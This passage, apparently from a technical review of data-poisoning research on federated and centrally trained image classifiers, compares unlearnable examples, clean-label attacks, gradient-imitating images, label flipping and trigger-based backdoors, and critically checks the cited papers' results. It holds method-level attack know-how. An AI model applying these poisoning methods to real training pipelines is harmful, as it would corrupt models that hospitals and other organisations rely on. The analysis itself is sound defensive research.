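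When the poison covers all of one class, the network can fail to recognise that class. Huang and colleagues added error-minimising noise to every training image of a bird, and the network misclassified most clean bird images while still recognising the other nine classes. *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* likewise reduced accuracy on the poisoned classes to nearly zero. In a face-recognition test, Huang and colleagues perturbed the photographs of 50 people in a dataset of more than 10,000. The network recognised those people in 16 percent of clean photographs, compared with 86 percent for everyone else. Fowl and colleagues reduced the 16 percent to 8 percent with class-targeted adversarial examples.

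This could matter when clients' data are heterogeneous, for example if one hospital holds nearly all the images of a rare disease. But if no other client has examples of the disease, the model can't learn to recognise it without that hospital's participation. Poisoning would therefore give the attacker an advantage over not taking part only if it damaged the class despite other clients' clean examples, or if the attacker wanted to appear to be contributing. The experiments that poisoned whole classes left no clean examples of those classes, so they don't test the first possibility.

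### Evidence from federated training

With one local gradient step per round, FedAvg matches training on the pooled data, so the results for partly poisoned datasets apply directly. Longer local training could change them, because a malicious client would then fit its own perturbations before the server averages its update with the others. A federated attacker also has an advantage over Fowl and colleagues' attacker, because the server supplies a trained model to compute perturbations against and the attacker can compute new ones as that model changes.

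Federated attacks are also harder after the early rounds, because each client then starts from a shared model that already recognises real objects. Such a model gains less from learning a shortcut than a network trained from scratch would. *When Priors Backfire* finds that unlearnable examples work less well on a network pretrained on other data. The shared model is similar to a pretrained network, although it continues to train on a mixture of clean and poisoned updates.

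In *Clean-label poisoning attacks on federated learning IoT*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues report a 100 percent success rate from poisoning 1 percent of the data. The attack aims to make the shared model misclassify one particular test image, such as labelling a certain cat as a dog. The malicious client slightly alters correctly labelled images of the class it wants the model to predict, so that training on them produces a gradient similar to one that would make the model mislabel the chosen image. The client waits until the shared model has nearly converged, because honest clients' later updates would otherwise undo the effect.

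The experiment split the data evenly among ten clients, one of them malicious, and the server picked five clients for each round. The 1 percent refers to the malicious client's own data, so it is 0.1 percent of all the training data, or 50 of 50,000 images on CIFAR-10. Despite the paper's title, the experiment used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, not measurements from IoT devices (internet-connected machines and sensors).

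This result is consistent with the weak effects of partial doses, because changing the answer for one image is much easier than lowering accuracy in general. Accuracy on other images fell by only 0.2 percentage points. Shafahi and colleagues' attack on a single bird image, in a centrally trained network, also used 50 altered images. However, when the client poisoned only 1 percent of its data, the attack took 800 rounds instead of the 100 it took when the client poisoned everything, and each round needed twice as many local passes.

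Several details weaken the claim. The success rate comes from ten trials, each with a different target image, and ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate of about 75 percent. Yang and colleagues formally define the rate as the number of samples misclassified as the target label divided by the number of benign samples classified correctly, which doesn't fit a test with one target image. The rates they list for a rival attack, 33 and 2 percent, couldn't come from ten trials.

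The claim that the attack gets past robust aggregation rules has even less support. The results listed for four such rules are almost identical to those for the undefended attack, and the column headings don't match them. Yang and colleagues also report an average signal-to-noise ratio above 60 decibels for the poisoned images, as evidence that people can't see the changes. This would mean a typical change of about a quarter of one brightness step, although the attack allowed up to 16 steps. Such a small change is unlikely to have had the reported effect.

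The attack combines feature poisoning with a change to the training loss. The malicious client adds a term that keeps its model close to the shared one, so that its update looks less suspicious. A client whose software follows the training protocol couldn't do this. The experiment therefore doesn't show how effective the altered images would be alone.

Other federated experiments also suggest that small doses have little effect on overall accuracy. In *Enabling Privacy-Preserving Cyber Threat Detection with Federated Learning* (2024), accuracy fell by less than 0.2 percent when up to 5 percent of the clients poisoned all their data. With 30 percent of the clients, the loss was 41.83 percent for detecting spam in text messages but only 3.25 percent for detecting Android malware, so the effect of higher doses depends heavily on the task. These figures indicate the effect of dose but don't measure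 the strength of adversarial perturbations. Targeted attacks also have difficulties, and *PoiCGAN* attributes the typically low success rates of clean-label attacks to features that aren't distinct enough for the model to learn. None of these federated experiments used the perturbations of Fowl and colleagues or error-minimising noise.

### Adversarial training as a defence

Adversarial training is a method for making models resist adversarial examples. At each step, the trainer perturbs the current batch to raise the current model's loss and then updates the model on the result:

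$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon_a} L(x_i+\delta,\, y_i;\, \theta)$$

Adversarial training resembles training on the poison, since both use adversarial examples with their original labels. But each perturbation in the poison is fixed, so the network can learn it as a pattern. Adversarial training keeps changing the perturbation, so the model must correctly classify every input within $\epsilon_a$ of the poisoned image. If the poisoner changed each pixel by at most $\epsilon$ and $\epsilon_a$ is at least as large, the original clean image is one of those inputs. A model that succeeds on all of them therefore classifies the clean image correctly too.

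In Fowl and colleagues' experiments with class-targeted poison on CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised accuracy on clean images from about 7 to 83.01 percent. Six other defences, including blurring the images and mixing them together, left it between 6.55 and 24.61 percent. The defence itself probably causes most of the remaining gap to 94.56 percent, because adversarial training lowers accuracy even on clean data. Fowl and colleagues cite a fall from 76.13 to 47.91 percent for a larger network on ImageNet. The method is also slow. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues used seven gradient steps to perturb each batch, which makes a training step take about eight times as much computation. That might be acceptable in a hospital's data centre but is unlikely to be on a phone.

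Some researchers have designed poisons to survive adversarial training. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) explains that ordinary error-minimising noise fails because adversarial perturbations can raise the loss again, and proposes noise that minimises the loss after such a perturbation. Wang, Wang and Wang (2021), in *Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise*, argue that earlier poisons consist of fragile features, which adversarial training teaches a model to ignore. They compute perturbations against an adversarially trained network and push all images of one class toward the same wrong class. Choosing the wrong class at random for each image didn't work. They also keep retraining the network that produces the perturbations to make it more like the victim's.

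This poison's strength depends on how its perturbation limit compares with the defender's. Wang and colleagues allowed poison perturbations of up to 32/255, four times the usual limit, and trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with different values of the defender's limit, $\epsilon_a$. The table gives percent accuracy on clean images.

| Limit in adversarial training | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
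|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean training data | 92.62 | 90.17 | 85.14 | 67.94 | 34.50 |
| Poisoned training data | 18.05 | 22.16 | 56.52 | 67.36 | 32.53 |

When the defender's perturbation limit is 16/255, half the poison's limit, adversarial training removes nearly all the effect of the poison. The defender's model still reaches only 67.36 percent accuracy, compared with 94.60 percent for ordinary training on clean data. *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (2026) reports that other poisons designed to resist adversarial training also work only while the defender's limit is less than half the poisoner's. The paper's own poison reduced accuracy to 45.55 percent in one adversarial training setting.

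Adversarial training on the poison from *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) reached 74.5 percent accuracy, which the paper puts 21.5 percent below training on the original data. That implies a baseline of about 96 percent, which looks like the result of ordinary training, so some of the gap is probably the accuracy that adversarial training usually loses even on clean data. *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) perturbs both the pixel pattern and the colours, and reports lower average accuracy across seven defences than 12 earlier poisons.

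Even a poison that resists adversarial training must cover a large share of the training data. When *Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise* left 20 percent of the images clean, adversarial training on the mixture reached 80.57 percent accuracy, compared with 73.98 percent on the clean images alone, so the model learned something useful from the poisoned images.

In federated learning, adversarial training has to run where the poisoned data are. Like the filter for vehicle messages, it therefore offers direct protection only on clients that otherwise follow the rules. Honest clients could also use it on their own clean data, which might make the shared model less useful to an attacker for computing perturbations. When Fowl and colleagues computed perturbations of up to 8/255 against an adversarially trained network, a new network trained on the perturbed data still reached 81.79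 percent accuracy. However, adversarial training would reduce the honest clients' accuracy and add computing time in every round, whether or not anyone attacked.

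## Which model updates altered inputs can produce

Unlike a model poisoner, a feature poisoner can send only the updates that honest training on its altered data produces. The harm it can do therefore depends on which updates the permitted alterations can produce.

The earlier logistic regression example shows how much each restriction limits the attacker. All parameters are zero, and a sample with features (1, 2) and label 1 has a pull of $(y-p)\,x = (0.5, 1)$. The table lists the pulls an attacker could produce from this sample.

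| What the attacker may change | Possible pulls |
|---|---|
| the update itself | any vector |
| the input, without limit | any vector |
| the input, with each feature between 0 and 3 | both values between 0 and 1.5 |
| the input, with each feature changed by at most 0.5 | first value 0.25 to 0.75, second value 0.75 to 1.25 |
| the label only | (0.5, 1) or (−0.5, −1) |

Tightening the feasible set shrinks the set of possible pulls, and each smaller set lies inside the larger one. Label flipping doesn't fit into this order. An attacker who must keep the label and hold the features between 0 and 3 can't produce (−0.5, −1), which flipping the label can. But an attacker who can only flip the label has just two pulls to choose from.

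Unlimited inputs reach every vector here only because the parameters are zero. For other parameters $\theta$, a pull $h$ always satisfies

$$\theta^\top h = \frac{u}{1+e^{u}} \le 0.28$$

where $u$ is $\theta^\top x$ for label 1 and $-\theta^\top x$ for label 0. A sample can push the parameters back against their current direction as hard as the attacker likes. It can barely push them further along that direction, because the model already classifies such a sample correctly. The limit is the same for both labels and for averages over many samples. In this model, then, an attacker with unlimited inputs gains nothing by flipping labels as well. Labels start to matter when the feasible set restricts the inputs.

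The gap between data poisoning and model poisoning is much larger for deep networks. Bouaziz and colleagues attack a network with 1.6 million parameters using CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 values each. The attacker would need about 520 images to have as many adjustable values as the network has parameters, and even that many might not produce a given gradient. Shejwalkar and colleagues add that the derivative of the max function, a common part of networks, is always 0 or 1, so data can't give it an arbitrary value. This argument is slightly imprecise, because the gradient for a parameter multiplies this derivative by other terms. But if the derivative is zero for every permitted input, no permitted data can change parameters that affect the output only through that function.

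### The equivalence for convex models

In some convex models, an attacker who may add unlimited data can do as much harm as one who writes the updates. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, proved this for personalised federated learning, in which each user $n$ keeps a local model $\theta_n$ alongside the shared model $\rho$. In the simplest version, training minimises

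$$\sum_n \mathcal{L}_n(\theta_n, D_n) + \lambda \sum_n \|\rho - \theta_n\|^2$$

The first sum fits each local model $\theta_n$ to its user's data, and the second keeps the local models close to the shared model $\rho$. Each user sends the server the gradient of its own part of the second sum, $2\lambda(\rho-\theta_n)$. Any gradient therefore corresponds to some local model, so to send a chosen gradient, the attacker only needs a dataset that produces the corresponding local model.

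If a gradient attack converges to a constant gradient, a fixed false local model has the same effect. In the proof, the attacker draws random inputs, labels them with the false model and supplies enough of them for training to recover that model.

Suppose the model has one parameter and ten honest users have enough data to keep their local models at 0. The shared model is the average of the local ones, so an attacker who joins as the eleventh user and wants the shared model to equal 1 needs a local model of 11. With more honest users, the attacker's local model has to be more extreme, and the attacker needs more data to keep it there.

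The theorem assumes convex losses, a constant learning rate and a gradient attack that converges. It also assumes that a user who supplies enough honest data will recover the model behind those data, whatever the other users send. Farhadkhani and colleagues prove that this last condition holds for linear and logistic regression. *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024), a survey, reports the equivalence but omits these conditions, which makes the result sound far more general than it is.

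When honest users want different models, no algorithm can fully protect the shared model from poisoned data. If two of ten users are malicious, even the best possible guarantee allows the shared model to differ from the average of the honest users' preferred models by a quarter of the largest distance between any two of those preferred models.

The proof relies on choosing labels, which a feature poisoner can't do. In linear regression, an attacker who can choose labels needs only one added sample to produce any gradient $g$. The gradient of the sample's loss is $(\theta^\top x - y)\,x$, so the attacker sets $x = g$ and $y = \theta^\top g - 1$, which makes the error exactly 1. If $y$ is fixed at a nonzero value and the attacker can change only $x$, a solution exists only when $\theta^\top g \ge -y^2/4$, so some gradients are impossible to produce even when the inputs are unrestricted.

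Farhadkhani and colleagues also tested the attack on MNIST with a linear classifier. Ten honest users held 6,000 images each, and the attacker wanted the shared model to label every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2, and so on. The attack succeeded with 2,000 added samples, 3.3 percent of the honest users' total, but the added samples could have pixel values outside the valid range. With valid pixels, the attack needed about 100,000 samples, more than MNIST contains, against only two honest users. In this test, the researchers also started training close to the expected result, so it confirms where the minimum lies but does not show that ordinary training would reach it.

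Deep networks generally fall outside the theorem. Swapping two neurons changes the parameters but not the function, so the data can't determine a unique set of parameters. The theorem can still apply to the last layer if the others are fixed. In a test of this case on CIFAR-10, the attacker supplied internal representations directly, rather than images that would produce them. Farhadkhani and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't quite data poisoning.

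### Images that imitate a malicious gradient

For deep networks, Bouaziz and colleagues used optimisation to search for suitable data. The attacker computes a gradient on some of its own clean images and derives a malicious gradient from it. It then adjusts the pixels of the poisoned images until their average gradient resembles the malicious one, clipping any value that leaves the valid range. The method comes from privacy attacks that reconstruct a client's images from its gradient. A solution must exist in those attacks because real images produced the gradient, but a malicious gradient may have no matching images.

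The study imitates three malicious gradients. Gradient ascent reverses the average gradient, so that training raises the loss. The orthogonal attack turns the average at a right angle to the honest direction, which should stall training. Little Is Enough shifts the honest mean slightly in every coordinate:

$$g = \mu - z\sigma$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of the honest gradients, $\sigma$ is their standard deviation in each coordinate, and the attacker chooses the $z$ that most affects the aggregate. Small values of $z$ keep the malicious gradient within the spread of the honest ones.

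In the main experiment, the researchers trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 50 passes through the data. Poisoned images that the attacker added made up 1 to 48 percent of every batch, depending on the setting, and the researchers ran each setting four times. This setup is closest to federated learning with one local step per round.

With plain averaging and stochastic gradient descent, a 1 percent dose of images that imitated the Little Is Enough gradient made training diverge in three of the four runs, although every image had valid pixel values. At the same dose, images that imitated the other two gradients at most slowed training slightly. All three malicious gradients kept accuracy at about 10 percent, the level of random guessing, when the attacker sent them directly, so converting them to images removed much of their effect.

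Converted attacks failed to collapse the same network when it used Adam, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's step according to its recent gradients. At 1 percent contamination, Little Is Enough lowered the best validation accuracy only from 67.1 to 66.3 percent. At 20 percent contamination, the best accuracy fell to 62.1 percent, and the network needed 22 passes to reach it instead of 4. Adam is not a general defence, however, because malicious gradients sent directly still held accuracy at 10 percent, and images imitating gradient ascent or the orthogonal attack could collapse a different type of network, a vision transformer, at high contamination.

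The attack worked best when pixels could take any value, less well when poisoned inputs had to be valid images, and worst when each poisoned image had to stay close to a real one. In the last case, the paper limits the sum of all pixel changes to 32/255, which would allow a total of 32 brightness steps across the whole image. That is far tighter than the usual limit of 8 steps for each pixel value, so the result may understate what small edits can do. Stopping training early also limited the damage.

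This attacker has several advantages that a feature poisoner may lack. It knows the current weights, the optimiser and the aggregation rule, and has clean images from the same distribution as the training data. It computes new poison at every step, and adds labelled images instead of altering existing ones. A federated client receives the shared model each round, but if it takes several local steps, its model changes after the first one, and images computed for the original weights would no longer produce the intended gradient.

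### Changing only the labels

*Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* considers an attacker with similar knowledge who can change labels but not inputs. With a fixed number of samples and classes, the attacker can produce only a finite set of gradients. It can still easily find the best one for each step, at least for softmax regression, which is logistic regression with more than two classes.

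The gradient for the parameters of class $j$ is the average of $(p_j - t_j)\,x$, where $t_j$ is 1 if the sample has label $j$ and 0 otherwise. Changing a label from $y$ to $c$ changes the alignment between the poisoned gradient and the honest gradient $\Delta$ in proportion to

$$\Delta_y^\top x - \Delta_c^\top x$$

The attacker computes this value for every sample and label, then makes the flips that lower the alignment most. This is the best choice for a single step under plain averaging, but not necessarily for all of training. Feature poisoning can't use the same ranking because the input also affects the predicted probabilities $p_j$, so the attacker needs a search like the one Bouaziz and colleagues used.

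On MNIST and CIFAR-10, flipping as few as 5 percent of the labels could lower accuracy or make training unstable. The attacker's gradients were on average 0.04 to 2.8 percent longer than those of honest clients, so a limit on gradient length would hardly affect them. For the same number of flips, the attack did more damage when the attacker had more samples to choose from.

In a two-layer network, label flipping did almost as much damage as the gradient attack Little Is Enough under two robust aggregation rules, trimmed mean and the median of each parameter. But the comparison favours label flipping because it matches the share of flipped labels with the share of malicious clients, and an attacker might need access to 10 percent of the data to flip 5 percent of the labels. Little Is Enough also used a fixed shift of three standard deviations rather than one tuned to each rule.

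### Evidence that poisoned data have little effect

Simpler poisoned data has been much less effective. In *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018) tried to make a shared model misclassify one Fashion-MNIST image of a sandal as a sneaker. One of ten clients added 1,000 copies of the image with the false label to its training data. This did not have the intended effect on the shared model, with or without slight noise on each copy. The same client succeeded within a few rounds when it trained toward the false label and multiplied the resulting update by ten.

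Bhagoji and colleagues blame averaging, which shrinks the malicious update to a tenth of its size. Another likely reason is that the copies produce little gradient once the client's own model has learned the false label, so adding more copies doesn't keep enlarging the update.

The experiment didn't test altered inputs with true labels. Bhagoji and colleagues exclude these clean-label attacks partly because the attacks require the shared model's parameters during training, which they say a federated client doesn't have. But in their description of federated learning, every selected client starts from those parameters.

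Shejwalkar and colleagues assume an attacker who never sees the model and prepares all the poisoned data before training. They attribute this attacker's weakness to the random selection of clients. If 0.1 percent of clients are malicious and the server picks 50 per round, only about one round in 20 includes any of them.

Even the small accuracy losses reported in the paper came from very large poisoned datasets. On FEMNIST, each malicious client trained on 20,000 samples, while an average client had about 20. With 0.1 percent malicious clients, the paper reports an accuracy loss of 2 percentage points in one place and about 5 in another. For plain averaging with each client limited to 100 times the average amount of data, it describes the losses as negligible even with 10 percent malicious clients in one passage, but as non-trivial and dependent on the dataset in another.

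Shejwalkar and colleagues did not test optimised inputs. They dismissed an earlier method because it took about ten days to compute poison for part of MNIST and had little effect. They left clean-label poisoning between organisations for future work, although they recognised that it becomes relevant if a hospital or bank removes mislabelled data.

### Why the results differ

The studies differ more clearly in how the attacker used the model than in the amount of poisoned data, which can't explain their disagreement. If the ten clients in Bhagoji and colleagues' experiment shared the 60,000 training images equally, the 1,000 false copies made up 1.6 percent of all the data, more than the 1 percent that usually ruined training in Bouaziz and colleagues' study.

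| Study | Poison | Uses the current model | New poison during training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farhadkhani and colleagues | added samples with chosen labels | to plan the attack | no | shared model reaches the attacker's target, in convex models |
| Bouaziz and colleagues | added images | yes | every step | collapse in three of four runs at 1 percent |
| *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* | flipped labels | yes | every step | close to a gradient attack in some settings |
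| Bhagoji and colleagues | identical or slightly noisy copies with a false label | no | no | target image not misclassified |
| Shejwalkar and colleagues | flipped labels | no | no | small loss of accuracy |

In convex models, a fixed dataset can be enough because the data determine the final model. Training a deep network on the same data can produce many different models, so an attacker has more control if it can read the current model and replace its poison as the model changes. Whether data poisoning is enough for a deep network most plausibly depends on the attacker having both abilities. Shejwalkar and colleagues reject this combination for phones, as explained earlier, whereas Bouaziz and colleagues deliberately grant it to give data poisoning the same number of interventions as a gradient attack.

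The comparison can't prove that this access causes the difference. Bhagoji and colleagues targeted one image rather than overall accuracy, and the attacker in Shejwalkar and colleagues' experiments was absent from most rounds. A direct test would use the same model and dose to compare the damage from optimised images computed once with the damage from images recomputed at every step. Bouaziz and colleagues leave limits on the number of recomputations to future work, along with attacks that use a substitute for the real model. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that one of their label attacks was weaker when its substitute had a different architecture from the shared model.

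*PCDM* (2026) describes an attack that requires less access. Before training, each malicious client uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to create a poisoned dataset, which it reuses in every round. Because this dataset replaces the client's own, the attack isn't a test of small edits to existing inputs.

Researchers also disagree about how many clients an attacker could control. Farhadkhani and colleagues cite Facebook's removal of about 6 billion fake accounts in 2019 as evidence that fabricated data can reach a learning system on a huge scale. A year earlier, in 2021, Shejwalkar and colleagues argued that a company whose service admits millions of fake clients should fix its identity checks before it uses federated learning. Fake accounts would let an attacker add data freely, which suits the constructions of Farhadkhani, Bouaziz and their colleagues. An attacker who can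 only tamper with a hospital's scanner has to work with the hospital's existing patients and diagnoses, and none of these five studies tests that case.

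## Changing inputs and labels together

Researchers often expect poisoning to do more damage when it changes inputs and labels together. Razmi and Xiong (2021), in *Classification Auto-Encoder based Detector against Diverse Data Poisoning Attacks*, call such attacks stronger because the attacker can change both. This is true if the attacker may change both but doesn't have to. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, describe an attacker by three limits: the number of samples it may modify, the largest change to each feature and the largest change to the label. Setting either the feature limit or the label limit to zero restricts the attacker to changing the other. Any attack allowed under these narrower limits is also allowed under the wider ones, so the best attack that may change both does at least as much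 damage as the best attack that may change only one.

This argument doesn't apply to the joint edit, which changes both the input and the label of the same sample, because the best attack may leave every label unchanged. Whether a joint edit does more damage than a single edit depends on the model, the data and the feasible set.

### The threshold example with false labels

In the earlier threshold example, two equally common classes lie around −1 and +1, and the classifier puts its threshold midway between the estimated class means. Suppose the attacker can edit a number of samples equal to 10 percent of one class, spread evenly over all clients, and can move each input by at most 0.5. The attacker wants to move the threshold right so that the classifier misses more class-1 cases.

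- With feature edits, it moves class-0 samples to the right, which shifts the threshold by only 0.025, as before.
- With label flips, it relabels random class-1 samples as class 0. Class 0 now has 1.1 times as many samples, with a mean of (−1 + 0.1 × 1) / 1.1 = −0.818, and the threshold moves to 0.091.
- With joint edits, it relabels the same class-1 samples and also moves them 0.5 to the right, to +1.5 on average. The mean of class 0 becomes (−1 + 0.1 × 1.5) / 1.1 = −0.773, and the threshold moves to 0.114.

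The table compares this with an attacker who can move the edited inputs all the way to +3.

| Edit | Threshold, moves of at most 0.5 | Class-1 cases missed | Threshold, inputs moved to +3 | Class-1 cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 15.9% | 0 | 15.9% |
| features only | 0.025 | 16.5% | 0.2 | 21.2% |
| labels only | 0.091 | 18.2% | 0.091 | 18.2% |
| both | 0.114 | 18.8% | 0.182 | 20.7% |

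A label flip gives the attacker a class-0 sample that already lies near +1, two units further right than an ordinary one. This helps considerably if inputs can move by only 0.5, but not at all if the attacker can place a genuine class-0 sample at +3. In that case the flip only increases the number of samples in class 0, which dilutes the poison, so the joint edit produces the feature edit's shift divided by 1.1.

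In this example, whether the feature edit or the joint edit shifts the threshold more depends on the type of limit as well as its size. The feature edit shifts it more when the limit is a cap of +3 on the final input value. Reaching that cap takes four units for a class-0 sample but only two for a class-1 sample. If the attacker could instead move any sample by four units, the joint edit would reach +5 and shift the threshold by 0.273, compared with 0.2 for the feature edit.

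The two edits do not reinforce each other in either case. With the 0.5 limit, the separate shifts add up to 0.116, slightly more than the joint shift of 0.114. An attacker who moved 10 percent of the class-0 samples and relabelled a different 10 percent from class 1 would also get exactly 0.114. Combining the edits on one sample halves the number of samples the attacker has to change, but has no other benefit.

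The example leaves out how flipping labels changes the class frequencies. After the flips, there are 1.1 class-0 samples for every 0.9 in class 1. The midpoint classifier is unaffected by this imbalance, but in logistic regression it would change the offset by log(1.1/0.9) = 0.20. At the clean slope of 2, that moves the boundary by a further 0.10, enough to put the joint edit ahead even when inputs can go to +3.

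The example also assumes that the attacker picks samples at random. Choosing the lowest 10 percent of the relevant class makes most of the attacks stronger. With this selection and inputs moved to +3, feature edits shift the threshold by 0.288 and joint edits by 0.279, so feature edits still have the larger effect.

In deep networks, changing the label can undo most of the damage from changing the input. This happened when Fowl and colleagues relabelled their adversarial images with the class that each perturbation imitated.

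### Comparisons outside federated learning

Razmi and Xiong ran the closest existing test of the claim. They attacked support vector machines, classifiers that look for the boundary with the widest margin between two classes, on pairs of classes such as 4s and 0s from MNIST. The attacker added poisoned samples equal to up to 10 percent of the clean data. One attack flipped the samples' labels, another optimised their features but kept the true labels, and a third flipped the labels and optimised the features. The third attack was the strongest and could cut accuracy to 60 percent with poisoned samples equal to 10 percent of the clean data.

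This supports the claim, but most samples in the attack with true labels got stuck in local maxima, where the search for more damaging features stops, so they hardly changed. This probably happened because small changes to samples well on the correct side of the margin don't affect a support vector machine, which leaves the search with no direction to follow. A sample with a flipped label starts on the wrong side and influences the boundary immediately. The experiment therefore shows that a false label makes damaging features easier to find, but it doesn't rule out damaging features with true labels.

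There is similar evidence from regression, where the model predicts a number instead of a class. *Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018) reports that attacks improved significantly when they optimised a poisoned sample's response value, which plays the role of the label, together with its features. Earlier attacks set the label arbitrarily and then kept it fixed. That label could already be false, so part of the improvement comes from choosing a better false value. The result therefore doesn't measure how much a feature attack gains from adding a false label.

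In *Truth Serum* (2022), by contrast, changing inputs as well as labels weakened a different kind of attack, which poisons a model to make it reveal private information about its training data. The attacker adds eight mislabelled copies of a particular sample. Exact copies worked better than copies altered by noise, by rotations and shifts, or by a perturbation that makes the model more confident in the sample's class, because the attack depends on the model's response to that exact sample.

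For very small models, the question could be answered exactly. Sosnin and colleagues write the whole training run as one optimisation problem, whose solution is the worst attack possible within the chosen limits. Solving it for feature edits, label edits and both together would give the comparison directly. Their experiments cover label edits and the replacement of whole samples, but do not compare these three cases. The method is also slow. With a linear classifier and 100 training samples, the solver could prove within an hour that it had found the worst attack only when the attack was limited to five label flips or fewer.

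### Backdoors as joint edits

BadNets, one of the two representative data poisoning attacks in the federated learning benchmark *SoK* (2025), adds a trigger to an input and gives it a false label. Unlike in the threshold example, the two edits reinforce each other.

Logistic regression shows why. Suppose one feature equals 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, class 1 is the target, and the clean model gives an image from class 0 a probability of 0.05 for class 1. Each sample pulls on the trigger's weight by $y-p$ times the value of that feature:

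| | No trigger | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| True label (class 0) | 0 | −0.05 |
| False label (class 1) | 0 | +0.95 |

Only the combination of the trigger and a false label links the trigger to the target class. A false label without the trigger doesn't change this weight, and the trigger with a true label weakly teaches the model the opposite, that images with the trigger belong to class 0.

A feature poisoner can get around this by putting the trigger on images that already belong to the target class. If the model gives such an image a 0.95 probability of being in that class, the image's pull is only +0.05, so the attacker needs 19 times as many samples for the same first step. This is one reason to expect backdoors with true labels to be weaker, although the attacker can reduce the gap by choosing images to which the model gives a lower probability.

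*Federated Art Chase* tested label flipping and a backdoor on the same ten clients, whose shared model sorts simple sketches into ten classes. The model was 97.5 percent accurate before federated training began, and the clients trained only its last layer for 50 rounds under FedAvg. In the label-flipping attack, malicious clients relabelled all their circles as donuts. In the backdoor attack, they added a white mark of 32 pixels to 20 percent of their training images, chosen from classes other than donut, and labelled those images as donuts.

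| Malicious clients | Circles relabelled (share of all circles) | Success of label flipping | Images with mark and false label (share of all images) | Success of backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0.6% | 0 | 0.4% |
| 1 | 31 (2.2%) | 0.6% | 242 (2.0%) | 0.7% |
| 3 | 888 (64.3%) | 12.6% | 843 (6.8%) | 21.9% |
| 5 | 296 (21.4%) | 0.6% | 1,234 (10.0%) | 31.3% |
| 10 | 1,381 (100%) | 97.8% | 2,462 (20.0%) | 54.7% |

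For label flipping, success is the share of 500 unaltered circles that the model classifies as donuts. For the backdoor, it is the share of 4,500 marked images from the other nine classes that the model classifies as donuts.

The paper attributes the weakness of label flipping to the loss that training minimises. With the earlier layers fixed, FedAvg approximately minimises the combined loss of all clients. The honest clients' circles still have the right label, so the combined data favour "donut" only when most circles carry that label. This fits the run with five malicious clients, who held few circles. It fits the run with three less well, because 64.3 percent is already a clear majority and the model still recognised most circles. Training may have been too short, since it started from a model that could already recognise circles and the success rate was still rising slowly at the end.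 The clients' sketches were also difficult for the original model, so the relabelled circles may have looked unlike those in the test.

Honest clients counteract the backdoor less because they have no marked images with true labels. The backdoor's success rose steadily but slowly with the number of marked images. The paper attributes the slowness to the fixed layers. The last layer has to recognise the mark from features the rest of the network learned for other purposes. Training all the layers would let the network develop a detector for the mark.

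In the runs with three malicious clients, both attacks used the same clients and nearly the same number of poisoned samples. The backdoor succeeded more often, but the attacker had to mark the test images, whereas label flipping affected ordinary circles. When all ten clients were malicious, label flipping succeeded far more often with far fewer poisoned samples. The experiment compares two attacks with different goals. It doesn't isolate the effect of changing the image or changing the label, because no run used the mark with true labels, or false labels on the same images without the mark. Each setting ran only once.

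### Generated images with another class's label

*PoiCGAN* combines the two edits differently, generating images that look like one class but carry the label of another. The attacker uses no trigger and aims to make the shared model classify ordinary images from a source class, such as one type of steel defect, as a chosen target class.

It uses a conditional generative adversarial network, in which two networks train against each other. The generator turns random noise and a label into an image, and the discriminator learns to distinguish generated images from real ones that match their label. The attacker gives the discriminator real images from the source class with the target label, so it learns to accept that pairing. The discriminator also receives images from the other classes with their true labels, and learns to reject generated images that carry the target label. The generator always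 receives the target label, so it learns to produce images that look like the source class but already carry the false label.

The experiments used three sets of industrial images of steel surfaces, power-line equipment and material textures. Eight of the 20 clients were malicious, and the server picked ten clients for each of 200 rounds. From round 50, the malicious clients trained only on generated poisoned data. The attack success rate was the share of source-class test images that the model classified as the target class.

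That rate averaged 83.97 percent. The abstract presents this figure as the improvement over rival attacks, but the results section reports an improvement of 15.57 to 30.8 percentage points. Accuracy on the whole test set averaged 85.13 percent, about 8.9 points below clean training, while the rival attacks lowered it by more than 20 points on average.

These results don't show that changing inputs and labels together is better than changing either alone. One of the compared attacks flips labels, but it follows the configuration of its original study, so it may have used a different number of poisoned samples. The other two manipulate the updates. No run paired generated source-class images with their true label, so the effect of the altered inputs alone wasn't measured. Some of the effect may also come from the missing clean data, since the generated images replace the clients' own data and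 don't correspond to particular originals.

A test that varied the generator's training time comes closer to the needed comparison. With too little training, the images barely resembled the source class and the attack was weak. With more training, the attack's success rose, then fell as the images became nearly indistinguishable from real ones. *PoiCGAN* notes that the attack is then essentially label flipping, and argues that it conflicts more strongly with honest clients' data. If so, imperfect images with false labels make a stronger attack than realistic images with the same labels, which is some evidence for changing both inputs and labels. But the test used only the texture images and didn't include real images with flipped labels.

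### A comparison that would show an interaction

To test for an interaction, an experiment needs four training runs: with clean data, with edited features, with edited labels and with both. If $E$ is the resulting error rate or attack success rate on a fixed set of test inputs, the interaction is

$$I = E_{\text{both}} - E_{\text{features}} - E_{\text{labels}} + E_{\text{clean}}$$

A positive $I$ means the edits reinforce each other. A joint edit can do more damage than either single edit even when $I$ is zero or negative, as in the threshold example with the 0.5 limit. The four runs need the same controls as a comparison of single edits, and a shared feasible set. Scott and colleagues' comparison of noisy images and false labels would need only one more attack, which would make both changes to the same samples.

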